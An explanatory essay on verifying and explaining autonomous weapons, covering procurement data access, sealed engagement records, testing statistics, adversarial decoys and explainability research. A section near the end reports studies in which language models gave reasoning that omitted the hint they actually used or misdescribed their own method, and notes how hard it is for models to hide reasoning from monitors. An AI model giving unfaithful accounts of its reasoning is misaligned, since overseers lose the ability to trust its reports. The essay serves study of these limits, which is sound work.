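Even a defence ministry may lack access to the training data for a weapon it has bought, because the company may have kept the data and sold only the finished product. The ministry should secure the right to inspect the data and to learn of later changes before it signs the contract, when it has the most influence. A country that imports weapons has a harder problem. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party to review a foreign weapon it acquires, but the seller's government may forbid the company to reveal how the weapon works. The importer can run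 its own tests, refuse to buy, or ask for a summary of known failures as a condition of sale.

The auditor has to be independent enough to report bad news. An inspector general or a parliamentary committee might do. Other states would find foreign inspectors more convincing, and arms control offers a precedent. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns by other means. But no state requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, and software inspectors would need access to the computers that these rules let a state log off.

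The value of disclosure after an incident depends on the rule that triggers it. If governments may choose which logs to release, they will tend to release those that clear them. A stronger rule would require them to give the logs to the auditor whenever there is a credible report that an autonomous weapon killed a civilian or a friendly soldier. The auditor could then decide how much to make public.

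### Why outsiders cannot simply inspect the weapon

Suppose an interceptor attacks only when an object matches its target profile and an operator has approved the shot. Deleting the approval condition from the software turns the interceptor into an autonomous weapon. The airframe, camera, radio and warhead stay the same, and the operator's console may too. A government could show inspectors the version that requires approval and later load the other one.

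Software is harder for inspectors to verify than missile silos, because a state can change it overnight or copy it to a thousand sites. Inspectors also cannot tell from watching an attack whether the weapon chose its own target, because a drone with no link to its operator may be attacking a target that the operator designated a few seconds earlier.

Because the Geneva definition depends on capability, an inspector would also have to search all of a drone's software for a dormant autonomous mode. The inspector would need access to the source code, and Türkiye does not accept that it has to provide this.

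Britain told the September session that states could build international confidence in the standards of their weapons reviews by voluntarily sharing how they conduct them. Such exchanges might help a state with little experience organise its first review. But they cover procedures and reveal little about any particular weapon.

### Sealed engagement records

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed a way to check attacks after the event in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). It assumes a treaty that requires human control of each attack. In outline, it works like this:

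1. The attacking force records the evidence of human control, including what the operator saw and did.
2. A computer calculates a cryptographic hash of the record. This is a short string of digits that works as a fingerprint, since changing even one second of the recording would produce a different string.
3. The force keeps the record secret, but fixes the hash and its time so that nobody can alter them later, for example by depositing them with an international body.
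4. If another state alleges a violation, the force shows the record to inspectors. They calculate the hash again and compare it with the original.

The hash reveals nothing useful about the recording, so a state can commit itself to a version of events without disclosing it. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so a force that made 10,000 attacks a day would deposit only about 320 kilobytes a day. The number of deposits would reveal how many attacks it had made, but the force could hide this by combining each day's hashes into one.

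A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the force sealed it, but not that the record was true. Sealing the record quickly makes it harder to invent a story after a strike has gone wrong, but a state determined to cheat could still have software fabricate an operator's approval in the instant before sealing.

A state could also leave out the record of an attack. Inspectors would need other evidence that the attack took place, such as wreckage or satellite images, before they could ask for the record. A missing record would then be suspicious, although the force might blame a broken computer. Inspectors could demand records only if the state had joined a treaty that gave them the right.

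Even an accurate record shows only that someone pressed a button, not that they used careful judgement. Still, if the log showed that an officer had approved forty targets at 20-second intervals, inspectors could ask what the officer had been able to check. A navy that lawfully used an automatic gun would have no individual approvals to record, but it could seal the time of activation, the settings and the supervising officer's name instead.

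The scheme is most useful to a government that follows the rules and wants to be able to prove it later. It would also help that government's investigators, who may distrust what a unit tells them. These benefits do not depend on a treaty, so an armed force could start sealing its records now and deposit the hashes with a national auditor.

### Commitments that already exist

Several governments that resisted the Geneva wording had already endorsed similar ideas elsewhere. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted "traceable" as one of five ethical principles for AI, meaning that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons also calls for AI technologies and data sources to be transparent to relevant personnel, who should be able to audit and explain them.

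NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists "explainability and traceability" among its principles of responsible use. The principle calls for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, and for NATO or its members to check them. Türkiye and Britain are both members. Israel endorsed the American-led political declaration of 2023, which asks states to make the methods, data and design of military AI transparent to and auditable by their own defence personnel.

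The United States, Israel and Türkiye have all accepted, at least as policy, that insiders should be able to understand and check these systems, which weakens the claim that the terms are too unclear to use. A government does not strictly contradict itself if it adopts a flexible principle for its own use but objects to an international text that others might turn into law. None of these documents is a treaty, and each leaves a state to judge its own compliance. They are fairly useful to operators and reviewers, less clearly useful to investigators, and of almost no use to other states.

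The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a full set of duties. For high-risk civilian systems, such as software that sorts job applications, it requires technical documentation, automatic logs, understandable instructions, and human oversight that takes account of automation bias. But Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them, so the Act does not cover an army's autonomous munitions. If a police force used a military system, the Act could apply to that use.

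The Act's preamble justifies the military exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force. In September 2026 the states negotiating within that framework removed the word "traceable" and did not replace it with a duty to keep logs.

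## Whether targeting algorithms can be explained and tested well enough

A weapons reviewer can have a modern target recogniser's complete code and all its training images and still be unable to say what it will attack. Most older autonomous weapons do not pose this problem. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, observed that the great majority of those in service attacked whatever met a few clear criteria, usually without any artificial intelligence. By contrast, the software in a drone that finds vehicles with a camera has usually learned from examples what to attack.

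### Written rules and learned weights

In a rule-based recogniser, engineers write down the conditions for an attack. For example, a munition that hunts radars might attack any source that transmits a certain pattern of pulses between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz. A reviewer can read this rule, check what else transmits in that band, and find before anyone flies the munition that many merchant ships' navigation radars do.

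Nobody can write a comparable rule for what a tank looks like from every angle, in rain, half hidden by trees. Engineers therefore train a neural network on examples:

1. They collect thousands of images and label each one "tank" or "not a tank".
2. The network turns each image into a score between 0 and 1 by combining the pixel values with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights.
3. When a score is wrong, a training program changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.
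4. The engineers fix the weights and choose a threshold. The weapon might treat anything that scores above 0.9 as a tank.

A reviewer can inspect every weight in an image-recognition network, but no single weight represents a feature such as a gun barrel. ResNet-50, a common network of this kind, has about 25 million weights. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers note that people cannot picture a function of 17 variables, and that no single neuron in a deep network determines the result. Some models are less opaque and allow at least a rough ranking of which inputs matter. A weapon may combine several models, and engineers who can interpret each one may still not understand how they behave together. For example, the navigation software may determine the angle from which the camera sees a vehicle, which affects the image the recognition model receives.

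An opaque neural network can still be consistent. Once engineers have fixed its weights, the same image produces the same score every time. But it is hard to predict the score for an image that nobody has tested. Software that keeps learning in the field is even harder to predict, because it changes after testing.

### Predictability and understandability

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if they can follow why it does it.

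People can predict how a weapon will behave without understanding how it works, or vice versa. If a target-recognition system has correctly identified tanks in thousands of desert trials, its users can predict how it will perform in that desert, even if nobody knows which features it relies on. A landmine is easy to understand, but the soldier who lays it cannot predict who will step on it.

Some unpredictability comes from a system's surroundings. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. However reliable it is, its operators cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what it will find. Wood replies that this is equally true of soldiers, and even of a simple computer program. He thinks the important question is whether people can predict what a system will do in a particular situation. That is the right question for testers,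 but a commander also has to know which situations the weapon is likely to face.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a drone's recogniser examines 10,000 objects in a district, and 1 per cent of them are tanks. It correctly classifies 95 per cent of the tanks and 95 per cent of the other objects.

- It raises an alarm for 95 of the 100 tanks.
- It also raises an alarm for 5 per cent of the 9,900 other objects, which is 495.
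- Of its 590 alarms, only 95 are tanks, or about 16 per cent.

The share of alarms that are real is sp ÷ (sp + f(1 − p)), where p is the share of objects that are tanks, s is the share of tanks that the software recognises, and f is the share of other objects that it mistakes for tanks. The table shows the results for the same software at different values of p.

| Share of objects that are tanks | Share of alarms that are tanks |
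|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A manufacturer that tested the recogniser on equal numbers of tanks and other vehicles could therefore truthfully report that 95 per cent of its alarms were correct. An officer who relied on that figure in the district would greatly overestimate the share of alarms that were correct. The same software would be right much more often in a valley where reconnaissance had found a tank company and little else.

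Engineers can raise the threshold so that the software attacks only when its score is very high. Suppose it then recognises only 60 per cent of the tanks but mistakes just one in 1,000 other objects for a tank. It would raise about 70 alarms in the district, and 60 of them, or 86 per cent, would be tanks. It would also miss 40 tanks. Wood assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will accept missing more targets in return for fewer false alarms, since the law requires them to presume that anyone whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

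A second sensor can also help. If it is right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of the camera's, about 78 per cent of the objects that both sensors flag will be tanks. But errors are often related. For example, a tractor under a tarpaulin may have roughly the same outline as a tank in both camera and heat-sensor images.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

The higher threshold is useful only if the software really mistakes no more than one object in 1,000, and showing this takes a lot of testing. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

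1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n

Three hundred trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100. Testers need about 3,000 such trials to support a claim of below one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. If a single trial fails, they need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the claim of one in 1,000.

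Independent trials are hard to obtain. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 images in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same tractor in the same field, they amount to little more than one trial. Good results in common conditions can also hide how little testers know about rare ones. If only 60 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow and none failed, testers can conclude only that the failure rate in snow is probably below 5 per cent. Four types of terrain, three types of weather, and day and night make 24 combinations, and testing each to the standard of one in 1,000 would take 72,000 trials.

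Simulations make it practical to run that many tests, but the network may not respond to simulated mud as it would to real mud. Retraining the network also means repeating the tests, because fixing one error may introduce another.

Delegates in Geneva disagreed in September 2026 about how closely tests should resemble real use. According to the United Nations transcript, Australia wanted to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations", and Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain thought simulations unnecessary where other means could establish how a weapon would perform. Utrecht University objected to deleting "variable" before "environments", because a state could then test its weapon in a few settings unlike those where it meant to use it. The calculation supports this objection, because its result applies only to the mix of conditions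 that the testers sampled.

### New terrain, decoys and deliberate deception

Engineers call a difference between test data and the data a system receives in real use "distribution shift". In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target recogniser that had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When the air force gave it images of several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence remained at 90 per cent.

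More data would have fixed that fault. But Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, argues that representative data is very hard to collect in war, because conditions are harsh, adversarial and quick to change. Developers can therefore be sure that some failures will occur, but they cannot say which ones. When UNIDIR released the report, he called the ways autonomous systems fail "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

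An enemy who discovers a failure will exploit it. If one in 1,000 ways of covering a lorry hides it from the recogniser, the recogniser will miss 0.1 per cent of lorries in random tests, but nearly all of them once the enemy puts that covering on every lorry. The 3/n rule does not apply here, because the enemy does not choose coverings at random as the testers do.

Paul Scharre describes a test of software for detecting people in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, trained the software for six days by having US Marines walk around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to approach without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. The software detected none of them, though a human guard would presumably have noticed a moving box.

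Mistaking something harmless for a target is more dangerous than failing to spot those hidden Marines. In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues made a plastic turtle with a specially patterned shell, and a standard image classifier labelled it a rifle in about four-fifths of their photographs. They had full access to the classifier, which an enemy would normally lack unless it had captured a working drone. There is little public evidence that such patterns have been used on battlefields, where simpler tricks may be good enough.

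Decoys fool people as well. Ukrainian officials told The Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The main difference is that every copy of a recogniser has the same weakness, so a trick that works on one drone will probably work on thousands until engineers correct it. Kwik and Van Engers add that an enemy trying to disguise their own forces may accidentally cause the software to mistake a civilian for a target. They also mention adding some randomness to the weapon's behaviour so that enemies cannot exploit fixed patterns, but this makes the weapon less predictable for its own users too.

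### Four ways to explain a classification

If testers cannot try every condition, it would help to know what the software responds to. A reviewer who learned that a recogniser relied on gun barrels would have some reason to trust it in snow, but if it relied on muddy tracks, the reviewer would worry that it might mistake tractors for targets.

Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the score. One way to make them is to cover small patches of the image in turn and record how far the score falls. In a 2016 experiment, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ten of 27 students trusted it at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of the images it used. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

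However, a convincing heat map may reveal little about the network. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several mapping methods by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. If a map reflects what the network has learned, this should change it completely. Some maps did change, but others stayed much the same, apparently because they mostly traced the edges of objects. Wood repeats an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which the map of the evidence that a picture showed a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the map for a transverse flute in the same picture.

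A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result. For example, the software would not have classified the vehicle as a tank without the long tube at the front. Engineers can check this by editing the tube out of the image and running the software again. But many different edits may change the result, and an edited image may look unlike anything in the training data. In 2021 Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested related explanations of why a system had recommended one insulin dose and not another. The explanations made people more likely to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and did not improve their decisions.

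Confidence scores are the simplest method. A recogniser is well calibrated if, for example, nine in ten of the objects it identifies as tanks with a score of 0.9 are tanks. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident and that simply rescaling their scores largely corrected this. But in 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration deteriorates as images become less like the training data, which is when an operator most needs a warning. Scores calibrated on a test set containing many tanks will also be too high in a place where tanks are rare.

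Researchers can also look for features, patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a wheel. Suppressing a feature to see whether the result changes gives better evidence than a plausible-looking picture. Most recent work has been on language models. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced some of the steps by which one of the company's models produced its answers, but their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The same year, a Google DeepMind team found that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features, did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. Neither result shows that engineers could understand a tank recogniser well enough to approve it. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, expected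 explainability to improve but considered it unclear how much progress researchers had made.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it. In experiments reported by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in 2021, people estimated the prices of flats with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but they were no better at estimating prices and were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found the same year that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether it was right or wrong.

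In a more encouraging 2023 study, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, people accepted wrong answers less often when an explanation made the suggested route easy to check. This suggests that an explanation helps when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone. For someone reviewing targets, a magnified picture of what the system identified as a gun barrel might be more useful than a list of forty weighted factors.

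In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and providing explanations made no significant difference. Few of the experiments involved anything like an attack, and trained operators may use explanations better than volunteers do. Still, the results give little support to the idea that adding explanations to the operator's screen can make an opaque system safe.

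Wood makes a related objection on military grounds. If a munition has no link to its crew, nobody can read an explanation while it is in flight. When an operator does supervise, a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, and a full one takes too long to read in combat. He also fears that explanations will encourage armies to cut training by suggesting that anyone who can read the screen can run the system. He would rather operators trained on one system long enough to know when it goes wrong.

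### When a language model gives its reasons

When a language model recommends a target, the reasons it generates may not be the ones that produced the recommendation. Because those reasons are written in ordinary sentences, an officer may still feel that there is no black box to worry about.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions together with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Claude's explanations were longer on average when they omitted the hint, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily an accurate one. In targeting, the hint might be a note in a man's file saying that a colonel already suspects him. The model could recommend him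 as a target because of the note but cite only his phone records in its explanation.

Another Anthropic study that year compared a model's account of its own arithmetic with what researchers could see inside the model. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of carrying the one.

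Other results are more reassuring. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to both questions, and justified it each time, in 13 per cent of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode did so in only 0.04 per cent. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor when a task was hard enough that they had to work through it in writing.

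A model's written reasoning can therefore reveal some problems, but the absence of suspicious content proves little. These experiments date from 2025 and did not involve targeting, and companies have since released more capable models, so a force would have to repeat them on the model it uses. Meanwhile, an officer can check the reasons the model gives. If it cites a phone record, the officer can look up the record to see whether it exists and supports the recommendation, even if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached that recommendation.

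### Does the law forbid opaque weapons?

No rule of international humanitarian law mentions opaque software. Kwik and Van Engers nevertheless argue that a state cannot use a fully opaque weapon and meet all its duties:

1. Before fielding a weapon, a state must be satisfied that it is not indiscriminate. Tests cannot cover every situation, and engineers cannot find and correct faults in software that they cannot interpret.
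2. Before an attack, a commander must estimate the expected civilian harm, and so must be able to foresee how the weapon will respond to the surroundings.
3. After a violation, the state must prevent a repetition and punish those responsible. If nobody can find the cause, engineers cannot correct it, and the user can say that the result was unforeseeable.

The third step is the most distinctive, because good test results do not rebut it. For many war crimes, the International Criminal Court requires proof that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who had no idea how the software worked could hardly have known that, so the software's opacity might protect the people who chose to rely on it from conviction.

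They object only to systems that offer no interpretability at all, and they leave open how much interpretability a state needs. They accept that no weapon is perfectly accurate and that the law does not require one to be. They also think a commander cannot realistically study an algorithm when lives are at stake, and that knowing how inputs lead to outputs is probably enough. A learned recogniser with reasonably faithful heat maps and a good test record might satisfy them.

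Wood replies that tested reliability matters more than explanation. If soldiers know when a weapon works and when it doesn't, they can use it lawfully without knowing why. He compares advanced AI systems to military animals, whose handlers can predict their behaviour without being able to explain it fully. He also notes that opacity may be harmless where mistakes are unlikely, as in software that flies a fighter jet in a dogfight.

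The comparison with animals works for a system that operates close to its crew. A handler can watch a dog and call it back, but the crew of a long-range munition may never see what it does. Wood still values explanations for engineers who design a weapon or investigate its failures, so he agrees with Kwik and Van Engers that interpretability is most useful before and after deployment. They disagree on whether a state may field a weapon that its engineers cannot explain.

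In his Lieber Institute article, Boothby asks whether test results are enough if the software may be reaching "right answers for wrong reasons". He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, and suggests that they set different thresholds for different uses. He grants that people also make mistakes, but thinks theirs are easier to understand and learn from. He also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system fail. That is too much to expect, because Holland Michel's argument about unforeseeable failures implies that nobody can write such a list.

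Not all advocates of new rules would ban a weapon just because it is opaque. Article 36 wants to ban systems that their operators cannot effectively understand, but the knowledge it would require of commanders is mainly practical, such as which unintended objects fit the target profile. Tests could supply much of that knowledge. The ICRC called for a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons in its statement after the November 2026 conference, as reported by A News, although its full proposal also covers unexplainable ones.

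The existing rules on attacks support a ban on unpredictable weapons more directly than a ban on opaque ones, because they refer to what an attacker expects and anticipates. But unpredictability and opacity are hard to separate in practice. Suppose two recognisers have each passed 3,000 trials in summer fields. Engineers have good evidence that one relies on gun barrels and turrets, but they don't know what the other relies on. A commander has equal reason to trust both in a summer field. In the first snow, the trials are little guide to how either will perform, and only the evidence about barrels and turrets gives the commander any reason to expect the first recogniser to still work.

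A state could therefore accept less explanation for a weapon it uses only in conditions it has tested, and demand more for one that will search unfamiliar ground. The state would still have to investigate mistakes. If a weapon attacks an ambulance and engineers cannot find out why, they do not know which other vehicles are at risk or whether retraining has removed the fault. Kwik and Van Engers argue that a user who cannot identify and correct such an error must withdraw the weapon.
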